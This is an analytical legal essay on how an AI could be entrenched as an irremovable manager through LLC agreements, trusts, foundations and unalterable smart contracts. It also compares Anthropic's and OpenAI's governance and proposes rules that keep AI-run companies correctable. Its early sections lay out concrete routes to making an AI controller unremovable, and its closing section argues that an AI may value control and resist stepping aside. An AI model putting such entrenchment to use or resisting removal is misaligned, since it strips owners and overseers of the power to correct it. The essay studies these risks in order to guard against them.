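Suppose Vera had founded Larkspur Freight, the invented haulage company, as a Delaware LLC. The operating agreement appoints a company called Pilot as manager, and Pilot acts on an AI system's decisions, as in Bayern's method. The other members have no votes. Amending the agreement, merging the company or dissolving it requires Pilot's consent. The answers to the first three of the four questions are that nobody can remove Pilot, nobody can change that rule without Pilot's consent, and Pilot's power never expires.

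The courts are the remaining check on Pilot. The agreement can eliminate the manager's fiduciary duties, so Vera's investors might be unable to sue Pilot for disloyalty or carelessness. But it cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise that courts read into every contract. The covenant stops one side from using gaps in a contract to cheat the other of what both plainly expected. For example, if the agreement let Pilot set its own fee without mentioning a limit, a judge could stop Pilot from taking all of Larkspur's profits.

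The covenant would not help members who simply wanted a different manager, because it fills gaps in the parties' agreement but does not override its terms. Even if Pilot acted in bad faith, a court might award damages and leave it in charge. It is unclear how a judge would assess the good faith of a manager whose decisions come from software, since lawyers usually prove bad faith with evidence of what somebody knew and wanted.

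No agreement can stop Delaware from amending or repealing the LLC Act at any time, and amendments normally apply to existing companies. A new rule that every LLC must have a removable manager could therefore apply to Pilot, unless Larkspur had already moved to another state.

### R&R Capital and the racehorses

An LLC's members can normally ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it when it is no longer "reasonably practicable" to run the business in keeping with its LLC agreement. Strine ordered the dissolution of a company whose two equal owners could not agree on its future and had no way to break the tie. Dissolution is a drastic way to get rid of a manager, but it may be the only way if the agreement doesn't allow removal.

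Members can also sign away the right to ask a court to dissolve the company. Two brothers named Russet had put more than $9.7 million into a group of Delaware LLCs that owned land and racehorses. Linda Merritt had the sole power to manage the LLCs. In 2008 the brothers' investment companies accused her of fraud and self-dealing. They also said that the state had cancelled most of the LLCs' registrations for failing to pay annual taxes or keep an official agent. They asked a court to dissolve nine LLCs, but for seven of these they had agreed never to seek a court-ordered dissolution or a liquidator.

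Chancellor Chandler (2008), in *R&R Capital, LLC v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms, LLC*, enforced the waiver of the right to petition for dissolution. He reasoned that the LLC Act's wording, that a court "may" dissolve a company, suggests a default rule, and that the right exists for the members' benefit, while the act's mandatory rules generally protect outsiders such as creditors. He also found a good business reason for such a waiver, since lenders often treat a petition for dissolution as a default, and one angry member could put the company in default on all its loans by filing one. R&R Capital's own loan to one of the seven companies included such a default term.

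Chandler saw "no chance that some members will be trapped" with people acting unfairly and in bad faith, because the covenant of good faith would protect them. He noted that the Russets could have used it against Merritt but had not named her as a defendant. He was too confident in the covenant, which gives members some protection against a manager who steals but almost none against one who is honest and incompetent. Members of a badly run company might therefore have to wait for it to fail.

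The last two of the nine companies show another way to keep a dissatisfied investor out of court. Their only member was one of the other seven LLCs, so the Russets' companies were only indirect owners and had no right to seek dissolution. They could still ask for a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the property, because the Delaware Code lets anyone with good cause request one, but only after the company's registration has ended. Pilot could probably prevent that by keeping an agent in Delaware and paying the state's $400 annual tax on time.

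Later decisions differ on how clear a waiver must be. In *Huatuco*, the operating agreement did not mention court-ordered dissolution. The judge treated the omission as a waiver because the agreement generally limited members to the rights it gave them, according to New York Business Divorce's *Contractarianism Gone Wild in Delaware* (2014). This result is harsh because a member can lose the right to seek dissolution without knowingly giving it up.

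In May 2026, however, Vice Chancellor Laster let Mario Kranjac, a co-manager of a group of LLCs called Dynamk, seek dissolution despite an earlier judgment that barred him from bringing any claim involving Dynamk without majority approval, as New York Business Divorce's *The Derivative Claim and the Majority Approval Trap* (2026) reports. Kranjac still had to prove that the company was deadlocked. A founder who wants to protect a manager like Pilot would be safer with the explicit waiver in *R&R Capital* than with a general restriction on lawsuits.

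### The founder who could not fire his officers

An operating agreement can also entrench managers unintentionally. Phillip McNeill founded McNeill Investment Group, a Tennessee hotel company organised as a Delaware LLC. He held all of its voting units, and his family owned about 65% of the common units. In 2023 he gave seats on its three-member managing board to the chief executive, Christopher Ropko, and the chief operating officer, Thomas Burdi. In return, both promised in a short letter to "vote in the same manner" as McNeill. A company lawyer assured investors that McNeill was still in control.

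The officers tried to raise $100 million for a new strategy but raised only $900,000 and spent more than $2 million doing so. In October 2024, McNeill told Ropko by phone that he and Burdi were being removed. McNeill later signed a written board decision and added the other two members' consent on their behalf.

In *Ropko v. McNeill* (March 2026), Vice Chancellor Fioravanti ruled that the removal of Ropko and Burdi as officers had no effect. The operating agreement required a majority of the board to dismiss an officer. Ropko and Burdi held two of the three board seats, so neither could be dismissed unless at least one of them voted for it. Their letter promised McNeill how they would vote, but it did not give him a proxy, the authority to cast their votes for them.

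McNeill also argued that a meeting would have been pointless because the officers had promised to follow him. Fioravanti replied that a board meeting gives people a chance to change one another's minds, and that Ropko and Burdi were entitled to argue against their removal. McNeill could have called a meeting and asked the officers to keep their promise. If they had refused, he would have needed a court to enforce it. Fioravanti had assumed, without deciding, that the letter was enforceable.

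The decision is a warning to anyone who plans to keep the right to remove an AI that runs a company. McNeill had the votes, the larger stake and a signed promise, and everyone seems to have understood that he would stay in charge. He still lost, because the documents did not give him the power to act alone. *Control Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) says that Delaware courts enforce "the constraints and gaps" that parties accept as well as their rights.

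The same strictness can protect members. Nossaman's *When LLC Amendments Go Too Far* describes *Lehr v. Aspen Power Partners*, decided two weeks after *Ropko*. The Court of Chancery held that certain changes to an LLC's governance and finances required members' consent, even though the agreement gave broad powers to restructure the company. A manager should therefore find it hard to rewrite an agreement that clearly gives members a right of removal.

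### Trustees and the court

In a trust, a trustee holds property and must use it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. The person who creates the trust, called the settlor, sets its terms. A trustee must be able to own property, which excludes software, but a company can be a trustee. An LLC that acts on an AI's decisions might therefore qualify, though states usually require a license for companies that act as trustees as a business.

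Courts have supervised trustees for centuries and can replace them. In *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), an appeal from the Cape Colony, the Privy Council removed a trustee, treating the beneficiaries' welfare as its main guide. Hostility between trustee and beneficiaries was not by itself enough to justify removal. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, lets a settlor, a beneficiary or another trustee ask a court to remove a trustee on grounds including a serious breach of trust, unfitness and persistent failure to run the trust effectively.

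Delaware gives settlors more freedom. Title 12 of its code lets the terms of a trust restrict the grounds for removing a trustee, much as an operating agreement can restrict the removal of a manager. But it preserves the court's power to remove a trustee for wilful misconduct. A beneficiary of a Delaware trust can therefore have a dishonest trustee removed, which the Russets could not be sure of doing with Merritt. The beneficiary might not be able to remove a trustee who is merely bad at the job.

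Beneficiaries or a court can sometimes end a trust or change its terms. Under an English rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end the trust and take it. American courts usually refuse to allow this if it would defeat an important purpose of the settlor. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court may alter the terms because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. The failure of an AI system the settlor had trusted would be a natural example.

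### Who enforces a purpose trust?

All these remedies work best when a trust has beneficiaries, who have a personal reason to complain. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries. English judges refused to enforce most such trusts from the early nineteenth century, after *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, because there was nobody in whose favour a court could order the trustee to carry them out.

Charities were the main exception, because a public official can enforce a charitable trust. In 2002 the trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company tried to sell its stake. The school that the trust supported did not have to sue. Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction, and the trustees abandoned the sale.

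Many American states now allow purpose trusts that are not charitable. The Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor name someone to enforce the trust, and a court can appoint an enforcer if the settlor doesn't. The Code's model text limits these trusts to 21 years. Delaware has no such limit, and a trust there can hold company shares forever. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, chose a Delaware purpose trust to elect directors to its board.

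A badly designed purpose trust could make its manager almost unremovable. Suppose Vera puts all her Larkspur shares into a Delaware trust whose purpose is "to operate the route-planning system". Pilot is the trustee, and the enforcer is another company that follows the same AI. The court could still remove Pilot for wilful misconduct, but neither company would ask it to. Vera's heirs might ask, but a judge would have to accept that they had enough interest in the trust to be heard.

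The trust's weakness is in who holds the right to complain, and a settlor can fix it in a few lines. Vera could name an enforcer who has no connection with Pilot, give that person the power to dismiss the trustee without a reason, and let a court fill the post when it falls vacant.

### Foundations in Denmark

Some of Denmark's largest companies belong to foundations, which have no owners. The founder permanently gives property to the foundation and writes a charter that states its purpose. A board of at least three people then runs the foundation and often chooses most of its successors. Board members must be adults with full legal capacity, so an AI cannot be one.

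A foundation can control a company while having no shareholders who could remove its own board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 it disagreed with the company's board over how many directors to replace. The chairman and six other directors left the following month, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the company.

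In Denmark, a public authority takes the place of shareholders in overseeing foundations that run or control businesses. This regulator, the Danish Business Authority, can remove a board member who goes bankrupt, does something that makes them unworthy of the post, becomes too ill to serve or proves clearly unfit. The board needs official permission to change the charter, so incumbents cannot strengthen their own position by rewriting the rules. A foundation normally has no end date.

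The supervisor checks whether the board obeys the law and the charter, and leaves business decisions to it. A foundation could therefore follow a poor but lawful strategy for decades. If its three human directors always did what an AI recommended, the supervisor might never find out, and if it did, it would have to decide whether that made them unfit. Still, the public does not depend on a founder to have reserved a removal power, as the members of an LLC do, because Danish law gives one to an official from the start.

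### Code that nobody can alter

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so that no single operator can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. Some smart contracts let the holder of a digital key change the program later. Others have no such key, and once they are published, nobody, including their creators, can edit or delete them.

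A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses programs called smart contracts to carry out some or all of its decisions. Members often vote with digital tokens, and the program moves the money without a treasurer. If nobody can alter the program, its rules are more secure than any clause in a charter, because the program will keep running even if a judge declares it void, whereas a bank will ignore a voided clause.

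Large AI models are too big to run on a blockchain, but one could run on ordinary computers and hold the key to a smart contract. Suppose Vera moves $5 million of Larkspur's money into an unalterable contract that pays out only on the route-planning system's instructions. If the owners later lawfully dismiss the system and turn it off, the money is stuck because nobody else can instruct the contract. Toll Brothers' poison pill had a similar flaw, since replacing every Continuing Director would have left nobody able to redeem it.

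Even when a program's code allows no changes, the people who run the network can override it if enough of them are willing. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in an early investment fund called The DAO and drained about $50 million worth of the currency ether. Most of the people operating the Ethereum blockchain adopted a new version of the record that returned the money, while others kept the old version going under the name Ethereum Classic. Such a change is too difficult to organise to be an ordinary way of removing a manager.

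### *Van Loon v. Treasury*

Programs that nobody can alter have already caused problems for a law that depends on ownership. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes many people's cryptocurrency, which makes payments hard to trace. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it because criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block "property" in which a foreign person or entity has an interest. Several users sued.

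The trial court sided with the Treasury, holding that Tornado Cash was an entity, that the contracts were its property, and that the DAO behind it had an interest in the contracts because they earned the DAO money (BCLP, *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*). On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). It reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owned or controlled these contracts, including the people who wrote them, because nobody could change or remove them (600 Camp, *What is "property"?*, 2024). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

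The court was interpreting one sanctions statute, and did not hold that unalterable code is beyond the law. Governments can still prosecute people who use such a program for crime, and Congress could extend the statute to cover it. But the reasoning gives developers an incentive to give up control of their software, as the creators of Tornado Cash did, because doing so can put it out of the statute's reach. If they had kept a key that let them change the contracts, the Treasury would have had a much stronger case that the contracts were property. A legislature that wants to regulate an AI-run organisation should therefore avoid rules that apply only when somebody owns or controls the software.

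### Wyoming's requirement of human control

Wyoming took a more direct approach in 2021, when it began allowing an LLC to register as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). The legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* let such a company choose to be "algorithmically managed", meaning that its smart contract, rather than its members, would manage it. If the code conflicted with the company's founding document, the code generally prevailed. But the law required that people be able to update the smart contracts of any algorithmically managed company.

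A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) tightened these rules. It abolished the separate category of algorithmically managed companies, so management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. It also replaced the 2021 rule on upgrades with a wider one, which requires every smart contract that a DAO uses to be "capable of being updated, modified or otherwise upgraded".

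The 2022 act also added a rule that a DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person" (Wyoming Statutes, *§ 17-31-114*). A DAO must also dissolve if it has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. Any interested party can go to court, and a judge who finds that one of these events has occurred must order the dissolution. The Wyoming Secretary of State's form for closing a DAO, the *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* (2022), includes a checkbox for the loss of human control.

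Wyoming's DAO law comes closer to banning an unremovable AI than any of the other laws here, but it has large gaps. It requires that the code be upgradable but does not specify who must be able to change it, so the AI itself could hold the upgrade key. The legislature also did not define "control", so one person who could alter the code but never looked at it might satisfy the law, even if the members could not replace that person. And the rules bind only companies that choose to register as DAOs, so an ordinary Wyoming LLC with the same software and operating agreement would not be covered.

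### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. The company that supplies such a contract, or deploys it for others, must include a way to terminate or interrupt it safely. It must also control access and keep records of the code and transactions, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains.

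If Larkspur sold its lorries' location data to a European customer through a smart contract, Article 36 would require the contract's supplier to build in a way to stop it. Article 36 would not cover the contract that lets only the route-planning system spend the $5 million, because that contract does not share data.

The rule may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting these requirements as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* instead describes the proposal as replacing the legal duty with technical standards. The EU has not yet repealed Article 36. Member states agreed their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize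 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### The forms compared

An LLC gives a permanent manager the strongest legal protection, because its members can give up their votes, their right to dissolve the company and most of their grounds for suing. Unalterable code gives the strongest practical protection. A founder could use both, with an LLC as the legal owner and a smart contract holding the money. The table assumes the founder has used every freedom the law allows.

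| Form | Who can remove the controller? | Who can change the removal rule? | When does the power expire? | Who can step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC | Nobody | Only people the agreement names, who may include the manager | Never | The Court of Chancery, mainly for bad faith |
| Delaware trust with beneficiaries | A court, at least for wilful misconduct | A court, within limits, or people the trust names | Possibly never, if it holds shares | A court, if a beneficiary or another trustee asks |
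| Delaware purpose trust | A court, at least for wilful misconduct | A court, within limits, or people the trust names | Possibly never, if it holds shares | A court, if the enforcer or someone else with an interest asks |
| Danish business foundation | The Danish Business Authority, for unfitness and similar reasons | The board, with official permission | Never | The Danish Business Authority |
| Unalterable smart contract | Nobody | Nobody, unless the network's operators rewrite the record | When the network stops running | Courts, but only against people and other property |
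| Wyoming DAO | Whoever can update the code | Whoever the founding document or code names | On dissolution, which the loss of all human control requires | A court, if any interested party asks |

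## How do Anthropic and OpenAI entrench their missions, and who can undo it?

Investors cannot vote out most of the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders choose the other three. A charitable foundation appoints and removes all of OpenAI's directors. Both companies say these arrangements protect their mission of making AI benefit humanity. Anthropic's insiders can probably undo the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI would have to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware to let it end the foundation's control.

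### Five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic completed its first public sale of stock, of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus filed in October, set out five classes of stock.

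| Class | Main holders | Votes | When the votes end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Never |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | After 90 days with fewer than three founders |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Never |
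| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | If the holder joins a rival |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Not applicable, but the shares generally become Class A if sold to an outsider |

Class T has no vote on general matters, and Class F has no vote on the trust's four directors, so neither the trust nor the founders can choose the whole board alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned public investors they generally could not change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google owned about 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

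### Any four of seven founders

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board. A majority of the members directs the share's vote, so any four founders can decide it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Issuing more stock does not dilute the 50.1%.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a merger, and 60% of the Class A votes favour it, then 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the merger passes. The other stockholders therefore decide when the founders deadlock, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences.

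The share loses its power once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, as few as two founders could control it, since they would be a majority of the last three. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story, says a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others cause for removal. Reuters had seen a September draft of the prospectus and reported that the count included founders "or their successors". If the LLC can replace departing founders, the share could keep its power after all seven have left, much as Musk's heirs could inherit control of SpaceX.

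Each of the seven founders held about 240 million Class A shares in October, or roughly a tenth of the company between them. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still help direct the Class F vote. If all seven did so, they would control most general votes with about 0.2% of the company.

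Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to controllers with small stakes applies here, since founders with 2% of the shares would bear only a fiftieth of the loss from a bad decision. The objection is weaker than usual if the founders care about the charities that receive the rest of their shares. Founders may also keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that two charitable stockholders had given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares.

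### The trust's four seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with places for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. At the time of the October filing it had four:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

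Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose one another by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, but the other trustees can reappoint them without limit.

On paper, the trust makes Anthropic's chief executive much easier to remove than SpaceX's. The trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive. Any four founders could also use the Class F share to vote him off the board.

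But the trust's majority is thin. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes another problem that existed in early October. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, which left three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he and the other two stockholder-elected directors could win most votes against the trust's three while the seat stayed empty. The trustees could fix this by filling the seat.

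The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Under the October charter, Anthropic had to warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If the trustees objected to a step, they had to rely on their directors to stop it.

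It is less clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. The board could still claim the decision under its general power to manage the company, but only if its members knew there was a decision to make.

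### Who can overrule the trustees?

Anthropic has had a way to overrule the trustees since it set up the trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explained the design, which they had drafted as the company's outside lawyers. It allowed three ways of changing the trust's powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.
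- A supermajority of the stockholders could make the change without the trustees.

The lawyers called the stockholders' power to act alone "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, making the trust harder to override as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. A deal between trustees and directors was no longer an option by February 2026, when the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

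For most of this period, outsiders could see only part of the rules. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that changing the charter's terms on the trust required a vote that met a "Transfer Approval Threshold". But it concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the secret trust agreement. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that would let stockholders override the trustees. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes.

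Delaware law makes it hard to overrule the trustees by amending the charter. The board would have to propose any amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust's Class T share would also carry a separate vote on a change that damaged its rights. Anyone who wants to overrule the trustees therefore has to do so through the trust agreement, for example by changing who the trustees are or how they must use their share.

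Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to its October filing. The cover of the prospectus does not state what vote is needed to change the trust's powers, but the new share classes narrow down what that vote could be. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust.

Class E's design supports him. The founders already win ordinary votes, so employees don't need a special class for those. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections", and the trust's powers are an obvious candidate. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

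The voting arithmetic is consistent with this too, if the 2023 supermajority rule remains in force and the Class F share counts towards it. Everyone else has at most 49.9% of the votes, so nobody could then reach a supermajority without the founders. The founders could not reach two thirds alone either, even with their own Class A shares.

Mowshowitz is probably right that the founders and employees together are the main threat to the trust, but it is less certain that they could act alone. If employees only supply the votes the founders lack, seven founders and a majority of the staff could strip the trust of its powers even if every outside investor objected. If employees instead have a veto on top of a wider stockholder vote, some outside investors would also have to agree. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which fits a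 veto better.

On either reading, different people now control the failsafe. Morley and colleagues presented it in 2023 as a safeguard for stockholders. If the Class F share counts, investors can no longer use it unless the founders agree, and the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to watch. Employees are not a very independent check on the founders, because holders lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, and many of those who keep it depend on the founders for their jobs.

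Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. That overstates the trustees' role, since they choose directors and do not manage the company. But when Class F ends, no other holder will automatically have a majority of the general vote, and the trust will still elect four directors. It will then matter a great deal whether the public stockholders can use the failsafe.

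Courts can also act as a check. Anthropic's 2023 trust agreement let the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, sue to enforce the trust. This is better than leaving enforcement to an ally of the trustees, but the company is an awkward choice because the trust elects most of the directors who would decide whether to sue.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

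OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later raised money from investors through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its power to appoint and remove every director, which OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general confirms. The foundation also has 26% of the equity, but its control doesn't depend on that stake.

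Attorneys general supervise charities, so those of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Under the California agreement, a safety and security committee inside the foundation can require changes to the company's safety procedures. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set similar conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits. The foundation also had a year to appoint at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. One of them is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

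The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no stockholder can vote them out. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of Anthropic's failsafe. The attorneys general are the main outside check, but they could also agree to relax the conditions. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said OpenAI might ask them to relax the conditions if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

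Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they dismissed company directors, they would often be dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms were stronger than earlier proposals, but worried that directors with both roles would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders cannot easily judge how well OpenAI's governance works, because the company has to publish little about it.

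OpenAI's safety committee also changes a release decision only if it chooses to step in. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and chief executive Sam Altman or his delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this, and investors could not overrule them. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

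An independent review attributed the board's dismissal of Altman to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think the directors were at least partly trying to protect the safety mission. Whatever their motive, the directors could lawfully dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without the staff who wanted him back.

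They had the opposite problem to the hotel founder in *Ropko v. McNeill*, who had the votes but not the right documents. To remove a controller, people need the legal power to do so and a way to keep the organisation running afterwards.

One episode doesn't show that a staff revolt will always defeat a board. OpenAI's directors gave little public explanation, and another company was ready to hire the employees. A board with a clear case and a successor the staff respected might have won. But an AI system that did most of a company's work could be as hard to remove as Altman was, even without staff support, because turning it off would stop that work.

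The trust's directors at Anthropic could face a similar revolt if they dismissed Amodei. The Class F rules give the founders some reason not to quit in protest, because those who do can lose their place in the LLC. If at least five of the seven left and stayed out for 90 days, and no successors took their places, the share would lose its votes. This deterrent is weak because a revolt could succeed well before the 90 days were up, and Altman's supporters got him reinstated in four.

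### Too strong or too weak?

Fried and Reiter call people such as Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation directors "guardians". Guardians choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of the investors' wishes. Critics usually say guardians will do too little to protect the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, concluded that a drift towards profit may be inevitable, according to Fried and Reiter's summary. AI companies constantly need investors' money, and employees paid in stock become "superstakeholders", who have a lot of influence and care more about profit than the mission.

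Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they can also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss fully protected guardians, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards guardians for benefiting humanity, because that goal is too open-ended to measure. Guardians may therefore take drastic action that harms both investors and the mission.

The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. They believed selling there conflicted with the mission.

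Consumers boycotted Unilever, seven American states divested pension money, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, so the directors can no longer cause it trouble.

Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The directors probably did not cause all of that drop, because Unilever also warned about rising costs in the same week, and its unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business became public the following January. The damage to the directors' own cause is easier to trace.

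Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the second failure because the directors who tried to remove Altman put the investors' money at risk and lost their seats, while he stayed in charge. Several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, though the paper does not identify which.

Both examples also support the view that guardians are too weak. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever had kept control of operations and finance and could work around them. OpenAI's directors lost because employees, many of whom owned stock, refused to accept the decision, as the Harvard note's account of superstakeholders would predict. If either group could have enforced its decision, investors might have suffered, but the mission, as the guardians understood it, would probably have fared better.

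The main danger seems to be guardians who have one drastic power and little support for using it. They may do nothing for years and then risk everything on a single decision. The OpenAI committee's power to halt one model is better than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because the company can survive a halt and the committee can reverse it.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has avoided trouble so far partly because a supermajority of stockholders can fire its trustees. Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" would make the trustees back down before investors had to use it. He said this in June, before Anthropic disclosed the Class F share. If the founders now hold the deciding votes, the trustees have more reason to fear angering them than investors. That makes the trustees more likely to do too little, because checking the founders is a large part of their job.

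Guardians at one company also have limited effect. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians will take the profitable opportunities that a more cautious company gives up, and they expect few other companies to copy either model. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. The law would bind the rivals too, but a committee would restrain a founder very little if the founder could replace its members.

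## What rules would keep an AI-controlled company correctable?

A company run by an AI is correctable if identified people can remove the AI and rewrite the company's rules without its consent. Five rules would go most of the way:

1. People have a right to remove the AI, and they cannot sign it away.
2. The AI has no veto over amendments.
3. Its appointment lapses unless people renew it.
4. A human or a public official can go to court.
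5. Any clause that breaks these rules is void, so nobody can save it by keeping quiet until the time to sue runs out.

These rules are inferred from the cases on human controllers and don't state existing law. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would meet only some of them.

### What company law assumes about controllers

Most sunset clauses on a founder's votes take effect when the founder dies, retires or sells shares, and software does none of these things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift as new people take over, while software can keep an exact record of its goals and check its copies for errors. Their claim is about what is technically possible, and a haulage company would also have to survive its competitors. But a milder form of lock-in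 needs no new technology. Suppliers replace AI models often, and a company can give each new model the same instructions and powers. Control then passes from one model to the next without anyone having to decide whether it should continue.

An AI also has less reason than a founder to step aside. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that founders give up control only if their share of the resulting gain is worth more to them than control. An AI owns no shares, so it would get none of that gain. If it valued control at all, no increase in the company's value would persuade it to leave. Some systems may not value control, and one that cared only about the company's profits would make way for a better replacement, but the owners may not be able to tell which kind they have.

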